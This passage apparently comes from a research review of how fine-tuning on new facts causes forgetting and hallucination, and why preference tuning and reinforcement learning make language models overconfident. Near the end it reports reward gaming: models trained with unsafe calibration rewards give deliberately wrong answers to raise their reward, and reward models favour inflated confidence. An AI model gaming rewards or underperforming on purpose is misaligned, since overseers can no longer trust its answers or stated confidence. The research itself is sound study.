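| Learned guessing | The model stops relying on what it knows | Any that it doesn't know |
| Limited capacity | New facts take up memory that held old ones | Any, once memory is nearly full |
| Interference | Learning a fact also alters similar stored facts | Those about subjects that resemble known ones |

### Invented cities and random identifiers

Kaplan and colleagues tested these predictions by teaching Qwen2.5-1.5B that made-up places were in real countries, which were picked at random. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The questions were otherwise identical, and the model learned every new fact in both cases.

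Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after fine-tuning on a million name-like places, but by only about 4 after fine-tuning on a million random identifiers. With identifiers, the drop was between 0 and 4 points at every scale from a thousand facts upward. Replacing the real countries in the answers with invented names or codes made little difference, as accuracy still fell by 38 to 41 points with name-like places and by 4 with identifiers.

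They also made intermediate names by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like place name with pieces of random identifiers. The table shows the results for 10,000 new facts. Similarity is the average cosine between the internal representations of the new names and those of real cities, measured before fine-tuning. A cosine of 1 means two representations point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated.

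| New names | Similarity to real cities | Loss of accuracy on old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The steady increase is good evidence that similarity matters. Limited capacity can't explain it, since the model had to remember the same number of countries for both kinds of place. But this was an easy test for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Choosing among 200 countries takes less than 8 bits, so a million answers come to about 8 million bits. Capacity might matter more for a model that had to learn far more.

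The evidence against learned guessing is weaker. If the model learned to guess whenever it was asked for a country, identifiers should have taught it to do so just as well as names did. But a model trained on identifiers could have learned to guess only for subjects that look like codes, while guessing learned on name-like places would spread more easily to real cities.

Measurements inside the model favor interference as the explanation. Kaplan and colleagues tracked how far the representations of real places moved during training, using 1 minus the cosine between the old and new versions. In all the models, these representations moved by about 5% while the model learned the question format. They then stopped moving in models trained on random identifiers, but continued to about 11% in models trained on name-like places.

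### How a fact about Bergadena changes the answer for Milan

Kaplan and colleagues explain the effect of similarity by treating the model as an associative memory. Each subject x has a key k(x), which is its internal representation, and each answer y has an output direction u(y). Both are lists of numbers. The memory is a matrix W that adds up one term for each stored fact:

W = Σ u(answer of x) k(x)ᵀ

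To answer a question about Milan, the model multiplies W by Milan's key. The result is a sum of the stored facts' answer directions, each weighted by how much that fact's key overlaps with Milan's. Milan's key overlaps most with itself, so Italy gets the highest logit.

Now suppose a training step teaches the model that Bergadena is in Greece. The step adds a term to the same matrix, which changes the logit of every answer y for Milan by

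Δs(y, Milan) = η · [u(y) · (u(Greece) − ū)] · [k(Bergadena) · k(Milan)]

The first factor, η, is the size of the training step. The second is how much the step favors answer y, where ū is the average of all the answer directions, weighted by the probability the model currently gives each answer for Bergadena. This factor is positive for Greece and negative for countries that the model had wrongly favored, and it shrinks as the model learns the new fact. The last factor is the overlap between the two keys, and it alone determines which old facts the step affects. Ren and Sutherland use a formula with the same structure to explain how training on one question changes the answer to another.

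As an example, suppose the answer directions are perpendicular and have length 1. The second factor is then 1 − p for Greece and −p for every other country, where p is that country's current probability. Let η be 1, and suppose that for the new place the model initially gives Greece a probability of 10% and Italy 30%. The overlaps are illustrative.

| New fact | Key overlap with Milan | Greece's logit for Milan | Italy's logit for Milan | Italy's lead |
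|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergadena is in Greece | 0.70 | +0.63 | −0.21 | −0.84 |
| Loc_fcfb46ee is in Greece | 0.05 | +0.045 | −0.015 | −0.06 |

If Italy starts with a lead of 2 over Greece, three facts like the first are enough to change the answer to Greece, while it would take 34 like the second.

In the experiments, the new places belonged to many different countries, so their effects on Milan partly cancel. What remains is a random fluctuation that grows with the square root of the number of facts. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that the chance of forgetting an old fact depends on the ratio

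m / (η · √(S/d)), where S = M × (average squared key overlap)

and that it rises as this ratio falls. The right answer's lead over its closest rival is m, the number of new facts is M, and d is the number of values in each key. A hundred times as many new facts makes the fluctuation ten times as large. The formula also predicts that facts with a small lead are the first to go, which fits the larger losses on maybe-known facts.

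This account doesn't fit all the numbers. With the measured similarity of 0.45, S is at least 200,000 for a million random identifiers. For 10,000 name-like places, S can't exceed 10,000, because no overlap is greater than 1. The identifiers should therefore have done more harm, but they caused a drop of about 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the names. Perhaps much of the measured similarity is common to all text and doesn't affect which country the model chooses, but the experiments don't test this. Kaplan and colleagues describe the account as qualitative and use it only to rank conditions. They also assume that keys stay fixed during training, although their measurements show the keys moving, and that every new fact has a different answer, although countries repeated in their data.

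This account explains how an old answer becomes wrong, but not how the model becomes confident in the wrong answer. In the example, if Italy and Greece are the only candidates, a lead of 2 gives Italy a probability of 88%. After three facts like Bergadena's, Greece leads by 0.52, which gives it a probability of 63%. Further interference could raise Greece's probability much higher, but Kaplan and colleagues, like Gekhman and colleagues, counted wrong answers and did not measure the model's confidence in them. Sun and colleagues came closer to direct evidence in 2025, when they found that learning a new fact greatly raises the probability of its answer even in unrelated contexts.

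### Questions the model never knew

Kaplan and colleagues define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. Their tests therefore can't show what happens on questions that the model couldn't answer before fine-tuning, which are the main focus of Schulman's argument.

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) propose that fine-tuning teaches a model a "blind guess" for unfamiliar questions. A model that can't link each unfamiliar question to its own answer can still lower its loss by learning how often each answer occurs among those questions. It then uses these frequencies to answer other unfamiliar questions.

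In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 2 7B on two multiple-choice datasets. In the first dataset, the answers A, B, C and D were equally common. In the second, the answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C, half the time each, while the answers to familiar questions were the same as in the first. Both models usually favored the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each letter, and the second's approached 50% each for B and C.

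This experiment measured confidence as the probability of each option, and it doesn't show confident errors. A blind guess is more confident when more of the unfamiliar training questions have the same answer. If B had been the answer to 90% of them, frequency matching predicts a probability of 90% for B on every unfamiliar question. Kang and colleagues didn't test a mix of letters that unequal, but they did try one-sided data on reward models that judge whether an answer is correct. When all the unfamiliar training answers were correct, the reward model increasingly rated unfamiliar test answers as correct, including false ones. For birthdays, though, a blind guess would be spread over hundreds of dates. Gao's argument also implies that a model that guesses missing information and writes as if it were certain will guess differently the next time. Learned guessing can therefore explain why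 a model gives an unhedged answer when it lacks the information, but it usually can't explain why the model repeats the same false answer.

If unfamiliar fine-tuning examples determine the model's fallback answer, changing the answers in those examples should change the fallback. Kang and colleagues replaced the answers to unfamiliar trivia questions with "I don't know", and the model abstained more often as test questions became less familiar. When they instead used "I don't know" as the answer to the same number of randomly chosen questions, the model abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar ones.

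Gekhman and colleagues tried the same remedy on their dataset of half known and half unknown facts. With early stopping, the original model answered every question, getting 43% right and 57% wrong. The model trained to abstain answered 58.7% of the questions and was right on 61.8% of those, so over all the questions it got 36% right and 22% wrong. After 50 passes through the training data, it answered slightly fewer questions with the same accuracy. The method requires a developer to test which facts the model can already recall, which took 170 answers per question in this study, and the model never learns the new facts.

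### Attention or feed-forward layers?

Researchers disagree about which part of the model new facts disrupt. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, point to attention. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major, and taught Qwen2.5-1.5B about 2,000 of them. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about half of those 2,000 and tested it on the other half. In some runs, they replaced all the training questions of one kind with questions about the 1,000 people the model hadn't been taught about.

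When the birth-year questions in the fine-tuning data were all about unknown people, accuracy on known people's birth years fell from 54.9% to 25.2%, while accuracy on their death years fell only from 65.0% to 61.8%. A small number of unknown facts severely reduced accuracy if the data contained no known facts of the same kind, but the loss was much smaller if it did. Larger models were also affected. Qwen2.5-32B lost an average of 74% of its original accuracy on the affected kind of question.

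Dang and colleagues measured the model's attention to the person's name as it began its answer. This attention fell along with accuracy. To test whether the drop in attention contributed to the drop in accuracy, they added a penalty for changes in the outputs of the attention layers. The penalty substantially reduced the loss of accuracy, both on the affected questions and on real facts from Wikidata.

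This is evidence that changes in attention contribute, but it doesn't isolate their effect, because an attention layer's output depends on the feed-forward layers before it, so the penalty restrained those too. On the Wikidata questions, attention to the name fell further with the penalty than without it, even though accuracy improved. Dang and colleagues explain that training on known facts normally increases attention to names, and that the penalty also blocks this useful change. When they applied the penalty to a model trained only on known facts, accuracy fell by 3.67% and attention to names by 9.21%.

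Kaplan and colleagues located the damage by training some parameters and freezing the rest. Their results for Qwen2.5-1.5B point to the feed-forward layers.

| Parameters trained | New facts learned | Accuracy on old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Second half of each feed-forward layer | 8.6% | 91.8% |
| First half of each feed-forward layer | 24.2% | 88.3% |
| Whole feed-forward layers | 94.1% | 78.2% |
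| Everything | 94.6% | 78.0% |

Training only the feed-forward layers made the model forget as much as training the whole model did. Zucchet and colleagues' small model also lost old facts while its attention scores stayed stable. But in the table, the model forgot more when it learned more, so the feed-forward layers may matter only because this model can store new facts there. In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, training all the attention parameters was enough to cause forgetting. The researchers could prevent it only by training just one part of the attention layers, such as the part that computes the keys.

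The two sets of results are easier to reconcile if we distinguish attention parameters from attention patterns. Changing a feed-forward layer changes the input to later attention layers, which can change where they attend even if their own parameters are frozen. New facts could therefore be stored in the feed-forward layers and still disturb attention to names. Zucchet and colleagues' stable scores are evidence against this as a general rule, although their model was far smaller and learned from biographies instead of questions.

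Dang and colleagues also found that performance fell more on questions worded like the training questions than on questions with the same meaning. They taught the model new facts through reasoning questions, such as whether a person's birth year is an odd number, then tested it on variants. Performance fell by 16.6% on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, such as whether the year is even, and by 6.7% on questions with the same meaning in different words. This fits an interference account in which the whole question contributes to the key. Kaplan and colleagues varied only the name.

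### Learning new facts with less forgetting

Kaplan and colleagues' main remedy is *self-distillation*, which trains a model on new facts while keeping its predictions close to those of an earlier copy. They first trained the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learned the question format, and froze a copy as the "teacher". They then trained on all the data with the loss

L = L_task + λ · KL(teacher ‖ model)

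The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of predictions, weighted by λ = 1. The table compares this method with methods that restrict the parameters, each at its best setting.

| Method | New facts learned | Accuracy on old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Weight decay | 90.9% | 80.4% |
| Penalty for moving away from earlier parameters | 94.9% | 80.9% |
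| Same, with important parameters penalized more | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| LoRA | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Self-distillation left accuracy on old facts only about 2 points below its peak. According to the associative-memory account, penalties on parameters work less well because they treat all changes of the same size alike, whether or not those changes affect similar facts. In an experiment with 10,000 name-like places, matching the teacher on only the 76 most probable tokens at each position was enough to limit the drop in accuracy on old facts to about 3 points, compared with about 10 points when matching it on 76 random tokens.

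The frozen copy also has to process the training data, which takes extra computation. A larger λ slows the learning of new facts and probably lowers the model's confidence in them. With λ at 1 and no temperature adjustment, the combined loss on a new fact is lowest when the model's probability for the answer is halfway between the teacher's and 100%. If the teacher gives Greece 10% for Bergadena, the model settles at 55%. Greece is still its top answer, so an accuracy test wouldn't detect the difference. The term weighted by λ also preserves the teacher's errors, because it pulls the model toward the teacher's answers whether or not they're right.

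Training only the attention layers suits developers who want to change how a model responds without teaching it new facts. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it kept accuracy on old facts at 93.1%, but the model learned almost none of the new facts, and its accuracy on the known training facts was about 4 points lower.

Both remedies also worked on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and responses that contains some facts. With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on known facts rose from 82.1% to a peak of 86.9%, then fell to 79.5%. It ended at 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% with attention-only training, both higher than before fine-tuning. A judge model preferred the model's responses over the reference answers 50.5% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, 52.3% after self-distillation and 47.2% after attention-only training, compared with about 39% before fine-tuning. The test had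 only 229 facts, so the net loss of 2.6 points from ordinary fine-tuning amounts to about six questions.

A more radical option is to change how the model stores facts. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) replaces some feed-forward layers with a large pool of memory slots, and each token uses only a tiny fraction of them. If interference is the cause, new facts should do less harm when they are stored in different slots from old ones.

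Dang and colleagues instead change the order of the data. Their method, KnownPatch, ends training with a small set of facts the model already knew. In the hardest case, all the facts before that set were new to the model. When known facts made up the last 20% of the data, accuracy on old facts approached that of a model trained only on known facts, and on Wikidata questions it was slightly higher. Even when only 5% of the data was known facts, putting them at the end worked much better than mixing them in throughout. That fits the limited success of replay in Zucchet and colleagues' experiment, which also mixed old facts into the new data.

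KnownPatch still helped with kinds of fact that the final examples didn't include. Those examples couldn't have retaught the missing answers, so the model must have kept many of them and lost only the ability to retrieve them. The method takes little work, since a developer has to identify only a small set of known facts. However, Dang and colleagues tested it on old facts, and the final examples might overwrite some of the new ones.

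## Why do preference tuning and reinforcement learning make models overconfident?

Base models are usually well calibrated, and the chat models built from them are usually less so. OpenAI's 2023 plots for GPT-4, discussed earlier, became the standard illustration, but they cover only one outdated model. Nakkiran and colleagues have since tested dozens of models on open-ended questions. They also explain why pretraining should produce calibration and why later training may not preserve it.

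### Calibration as a by-product of prediction

An argument similar to Kalai and colleagues' rescaling argument, described earlier, applies to semantic confidence. Suppose a model has a semantic confidence of 70% on a set of questions, but its most common answer is right on only 60% of them. Scaling down the probability of every wording of that answer until they total 60%, and scaling up all the other answers to compensate, would lower the model's average loss on these questions by about 0.023. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated in semantic confidence exactly when no adjustment of this kind can lower its loss.

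Pretraining could still miss an improvement such as making all "Paris" answers less likely. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn, and then ask when this one is easy. Because a model writes one token at a time, it must adjust the probabilities of its first token before the wording of the answer is settled. This requires an estimate of how often it will end up at each answer. The researchers prove that a small circuit can compute the adjusted token probabilities from such estimates, so the adjustment is easy to represent, but the proof doesn't show that training will find it.

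The model only has to predict which answers it is likely to give, not which of them is right. This should be easy for a question about a capital city and hard for a long calculation.

### Three predictions and their results

Nakkiran and colleagues draw three predictions from this account. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. Reinforcement learning and preference tuning can break calibration, because they don't minimize cross-entropy loss. Step-by-step reasoning can break it too, because a model can't predict its final answer before it has worked through the problem.

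They tested these predictions in over 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. The questions came from four datasets: grade-school mathematics, competition-level mathematics, trivia, and the hard factual questions of SimpleQA. For each question, they sampled 50 answers and compared semantic confidence with the accuracy of the most common answer. They asked the models to answer in a short phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics, after written reasoning.

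Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or a sentence. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones.

Nakkiran and colleagues found that many of the instruction-tuned models they tested were miscalibrated, typically by being overconfident. To see which training stage was responsible, they compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version with only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) were better calibrated than a version that also had direct preference optimisation (DPO), which was significantly miscalibrated. This suggests that preference tuning caused the miscalibration, but the comparison covered only one family of models.

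Written reasoning also harmed calibration in mathematics, though it made base models underconfident. Their most common answer to grade-school problems was almost always right, but many samples often disagreed with it. If 30 of 50 samples agree on the right answer, for example, semantic confidence is only 60%. Tuned models that wrote out their reasoning were underconfident on grade-school problems and overconfident on competition problems, so post-training doesn't push every kind of answer toward overconfidence.

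Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism directly. They trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from a grade-school problem alone, how the model's own answers would be distributed. Calibration was better where this prediction was easier to learn, as the theory requires, though the result is a correlation within one model family and one dataset.

The theory covers only questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect it to fail on tests such as TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions.

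### What a right-or-wrong reward favors

Cross-entropy loss and a right-or-wrong reward have different optima, even when both use the same correct answers. Suppose a model faces many questions it can't tell apart, and answer A is right for 40% of them, B for 35% and C for 25%. The model gives these answers probabilities p(A), p(B) and p(C).

| Probabilities of A, B and C | Average cross-entropy loss | Average reward |
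|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 1.081 | 0.345 |
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 1.201 | 0.370 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.771 | 0.398 |
| 1, 0, 0 | infinite | 0.400 |

The loss is lowest in the first row, where the probabilities match the frequencies. The reward is highest in the last. If b(i) is the share of questions for which answer i is right, the average reward is

R = Σ b(i) p(i)

This is a weighted average of the b(i), so it can't exceed the largest of them, 0.40, and it reaches that value only when A has all the probability. The slope of the reward with respect to the logit of answer i is

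∂R/∂z(i) = p(i) · (b(i) − R)

Training therefore raises the logit of any answer whose reward is above the current average and lowers the rest. In the first row, the slopes are 0.022 for A, 0.002 for B and −0.024 for C. At first, B's logit rises slightly along with A's. Once the average reward passes 0.35, B is below average and its logit starts to fall.

After this process, the model answers A every time. Its semantic confidence is 100% and its accuracy is 40%, so it is overconfident by 60 percentage points. The reward has raised the accuracy of a single sampled answer from 34.5% to 40%, as intended, but the answer probabilities no longer show how close B was to A.

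The same argument applies to the reward model in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The average reward is also a weighted sum, so it is highest when the model puts all its probability on the response with the highest expected score. If several answers are equally likely to be right, however, the average reward is the same no matter how the model divides its probability among them. A model with no information about a birthday scores 1/365 on average whether it spreads its guesses across the year or always names the same date.

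In RLHF, developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which limits how much probability concentrates on one answer. If the penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the model starts from matched frequencies, the best probabilities are proportional to b(i)·e^(b(i)/β). The three answers end at about 60%, 32% and 8% when β is 0.1, but A gets more than 99% when β is 0.01.

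GRPO, a common algorithm for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), samples several responses to each question and scores each one against the group. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the formula, which apart from a tiny constant is

advantage(i) = (R(i) − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If five of eight responses are right, each right one has an advantage of 0.77 and each wrong one −1.29. Training makes the right ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely, which can also trigger the squeezing effect described in an earlier section. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update. A false answer that the model gives every time can therefore remain after training, even when the reward is accurate.

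*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracked confidence while training Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics. On AIME 2024 competition problems, average confidence rose steadily from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Accuracy also improved, but the model became overconfident in its wrong answers.

### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues consider a model that can say "I don't know" instead of answering. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so an answer with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

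"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten popular benchmarks. Nine graded answers as simply right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give "I don't know" partial credit, but possibly less than it gave a fair answer that contained a hallucination. Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and models, so rewarding guesses can influence a model's behavior even if no one trains it on the test questions.

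Their remedy is to penalize errors. For a chosen confidence threshold t, a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The table applies it to answer A from the example, which is right 40% of the time.

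| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score of answering A | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | Answer |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.20 | Answer |
| 0.50 | 1 | −0.20 | Abstain |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.40 | Abstain |

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and several national exams have used them. Kalai and colleagues add that test writers should include the penalty in the question itself, because the right confidence threshold for answering depends on how much harm an error would do. They call this an open rubric.

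In the journal version, Kalai and colleagues tried open rubrics on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. They also tried a simple check to reduce hallucination, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Without a stated rubric, this check lowered Gemini's accuracy from 71% to 61%, but raised its score with a penalty of 1 per error from 0.43 to 0.52, because the model made far fewer errors. The same trade-off appeared in the other three models, so a developer who ranks models by accuracy would reject the check.

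Stating the rubric helped even without the check. Grok's score with a penalty of 1 rose from 0.02 to 0.22. But when the rubric set the threshold at 75% or 90%, all four models scored below zero without the check and would have done better by never answering. At the 75% threshold, a negative score means that fewer than three quarters of the answers they gave were right. This is good evidence of overconfidence, although it comes from the models' decisions to answer and not from any of the three measures of confidence.

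With open rubrics, the check improved scores at every penalty, including zero. At zero penalty, the models picked the better of two answers instead of abstaining, so that result is less informative than it looks.

The grading argument explains why models guess, but not why they repeat the same guess.

### What raters and reward models prefer

In preference tuning, the reward depends on people's judgements, or on a reward model that imitates them, and both react to how sure an answer sounds. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that a reward model gave average scores of 4.03 to plain statements, 0.82 to statements with emphatic phrases and −1.86 to statements with hedges. Models trained with RLHF used more emphatic phrases than hedges, while base models and models with only instruction tuning did the reverse.

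Human raters showed a similar dislike of hedging, but they chose plain statements slightly more often than emphatic ones. Raters may therefore make models sound certain mainly by penalizing expressions of doubt.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested reward models by attaching different numerical confidence scores to the same response. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the version with the higher confidence score, whether raters had originally chosen or rejected the response. If a model can earn a higher reward by writing "95%" instead of "60%" after any answer, training will favor "95%" after every answer. This bias can raise the model's stated confidence without changing how often it gives each answer.

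Preference tuning affects probabilities too. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) finds that overconfidence is the main failure in models tuned with DPO when the test questions differ from the data used to correct the models' calibration.

### Confidence before and after instruction tuning

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) measured how instruction tuning changes option probabilities and stated confidence by comparing base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on three multiple-choice tests. In all nine comparisons, the tuned model spread its probability less widely over the options and stated higher confidence. The table shows the results for Llama, with the base model's figure first.

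| Test | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | ECE of option probabilities | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 82.2% → 82.2% | 49.2% → 90.4% | 0.080 → 0.085 | 0.330 → 0.085 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 64.1% → 68.4% | 48.2% → 91.8% | 0.005 → 0.059 | 0.166 → 0.237 |
| CommonsenseQA | 70.8% → 75.9% | 46.8% → 91.1% | 0.077 → 0.115 | 0.240 → 0.159 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) of the option probabilities rose in all nine comparisons, while the ECE of stated confidence fell in six. That improvement is partly coincidental. The Llama base model's stated confidence was about 48% on every test and the tuned model's was about 91%, so neither adjusted much to the difficulty of the test. On the easy science questions, the tuned model's 90% was closer to the true accuracy than the base model's 49%.

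Proskurina and colleagues also asked whether more confident models use a narrower range of words. They generated five explanations for each answer. After tuning, the explanations were more similar to one another in every comparison, but the variety of word pairs within them fell in six comparisons and rose in three. On CommonsenseQA, both patterns held for most models when the researchers matched the explanations' lengths and compared only questions where the base and tuned models chose the same answer. Changes in wording didn't track changes in calibration. Still, greater similarity between explanations makes repeated sampling a weaker check on a model, because the samples provide less independent evidence.

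The chat format makes overconfidence worse. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested base and tuned versions of six models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU. Tuning raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of the option probabilities by an average of 0.131. Adding the markers that divide a chat into user and assistant messages raised it by another 0.027.

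The researchers then showed a model a question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The same answer appeared either in the assistant's message, as if the model had given it, or in the user's message. Confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, by an average of 18 percentage points when the model stated a percentage and 27 when it chose from a scale running from "very low" to "very high". The difference was 16 points when the researchers instead measured the probability of the word "true". They call this an ownership bias.

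The finding suggests that presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for the model's confidence could reduce overconfidence. Doing so improved calibration for every model and every way of asking, though a few of the differences were not significant. The size of the improvement may be misleading, because the researchers asked about all four options for each question, three of which are wrong. Almost anything that lowers an overconfident model's stated confidence would therefore improve its score on this test. In normal use, the model would judge only its preferred answer, which is right much more often.

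### Can supervised fine-tuning preserve calibration?

SFT uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, so under Nakkiran and colleagues' theory, a fine-tuned model can stay calibrated. The SFT version of Mistral-7B stayed nearly calibrated, but in the experiments by Huang's group described earlier, SFT alone usually made calibration worse. Proskurina's and Sanz-Guerrero's studies compare base models with finished chat models, which may have gone through several kinds of training, so their results can't settle whether SFT alone harms calibration.

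One possible cause is overfitting. The theory requires a model whose loss on new text can't easily be improved, which is a stronger condition than low training loss. Nakkiran and colleagues think this difference explains why base models are calibrated while image classifiers often aren't. Language model developers monitor loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises, whereas classifier developers monitor accuracy and often train past that point. Making several passes over a small fine-tuning set is more like training a classifier this way.

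The direct evidence for overfitting is mixed. *Confident in a Confidence Score* measures how well confidence scores rank good answers above bad ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. In one set of runs on reading-comprehension questions, the result for average token probability rose from 0.064 to 0.364 after a single training pass. It was 0.345 by the end of training, a difference within the variation between runs. The result for another confidence score fell steadily on the same task, from 0.094 to −0.039 and then to −0.238. Like the study's other figures, these don't measure calibration.

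The other possible explanation is distribution shift, where the test questions differ from the training examples. A model could be calibrated on new examples like those in its tuning data and still be overconfident on an exam. Huang and colleagues favor this explanation. They cite theoretical work in which staying both accurate and calibrated under such a shift depends on the diversity of a model's internal features. Fine-tuning may reduce that diversity. The rise in confidence on Yoruba questions also fits this explanation.

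Distribution shift can also make remedies for overconfidence harmful. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* compares several methods of training a model to be better calibrated. These methods left general ability about the same or slightly better when the calibration data resembled the test data. When the two differed, one method lowered average accuracy on five standard benchmarks by 21.3 points, and label smoothing also did severe damage.

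*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) provides evidence that the cross-entropy loss is not the cause of overconfidence. After fine-tuning on answers drawn from known probability distributions, the 12 models tested were much better at producing answers with the right frequencies, even for types of distribution not in the training data, though many got worse at grade-school mathematics. Although matching a distribution described in the prompt is a different task from knowing how reliable one's facts are, the experiment shows that SFT can improve a model's probabilities when the training answers follow the right distribution. Ordinary instruction data usually has only one answer per prompt, so training on it rewards certainty about that answer.

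Distribution shift seems the better explanation for the exam results, but a clean test would have to separate the two causes by measuring calibration after each pass, both on fresh examples from the tuning set and on unrelated questions.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

If a right-or-wrong reward ignores confidence, developers can change the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model write an answer followed by a stated confidence q between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward works out to

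p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero when the stated confidence equals the model's true chance of being right, and any other value lowers the reward. The remaining reward, p², is highest for the answer most likely to be right. In the example above, the best policy is still to answer A every time, but with a stated confidence of 40%. The method therefore corrects stated confidence but leaves semantic confidence at 100%.

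Not every scoring rule that rewards accurate confidence would work. If Damani and colleagues had used the logarithm of the probability instead of the Brier score, a calibrated model that was 40% sure of its best answer would get an average reward of −0.27 for giving it. The model could get zero by giving an answer that was certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0%. The wrong answer would bring a higher reward whenever the best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right.

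Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. Two thirds of the questions had one or both of the needed paragraphs removed. The table gives the ECE of the model's stated confidence, except in the third row, where the confidence comes from a second model trained to judge the first one's answers.

| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | ECE on HotpotQA | Accuracy on six other tests | ECE on six other tests |
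|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, separate judge | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the right-or-wrong reward reduced the calibration error because accuracy rose toward the model's already excessive confidence. On other tests, accuracy hardly changed and calibration got worse. In both cases, the model's stated confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.50). Adding the Brier score to the reward raised the AUROC to 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on the other tests, though the expected calibration error (ECE) on unfamiliar tests was still large, at 0.21.

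The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward still had some information about its uncertainty in its token probabilities. The average probability of its answer tokens ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than the stated confidence of the Brier-trained model. But these probabilities were far too high, with an ECE of 0.36. Damani and colleagues explain that the model usually settles on an answer while reasoning, so the answer tokens are nearly certain by the time it writes them.

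Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, worked out which rewards are safe from deliberate errors. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. An accurate stated confidence is optimal if there is a function h, negative everywhere, for which

f′(c) = (c − 1)·h(c) and g′(c) = c·h(c)

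The slope of the expected reward is then h(c)·(c − p), so raising c increases the expected reward until c reaches p and lowers it after that. A model never gains by answering wrongly on purpose if a right answer with almost no stated confidence also gets at least as much reward as a wrong one. Damani and colleagues' reward meets both conditions. Doubling the weight on the Brier score violates the second, and a model that is 40% sure then gets more expected reward by answering wrongly on purpose. Tan and colleagues found that models trained with unsafe rewards exploited them selectively on real datasets.

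They also connect these rewards to Kalai and colleagues' penalties. Stating a confidence of c is like taking every exam whose threshold is below c. If an examiner draws the threshold t at random with density 2(1 − t), so that low thresholds are more common, the average score equals Damani and colleagues' reward. Other densities give rewards that penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse, and models trained on them tended to err in the expected direction. The plain right-or-wrong reward is at the overconfident end of this range because it doesn't penalize any stated confidence.

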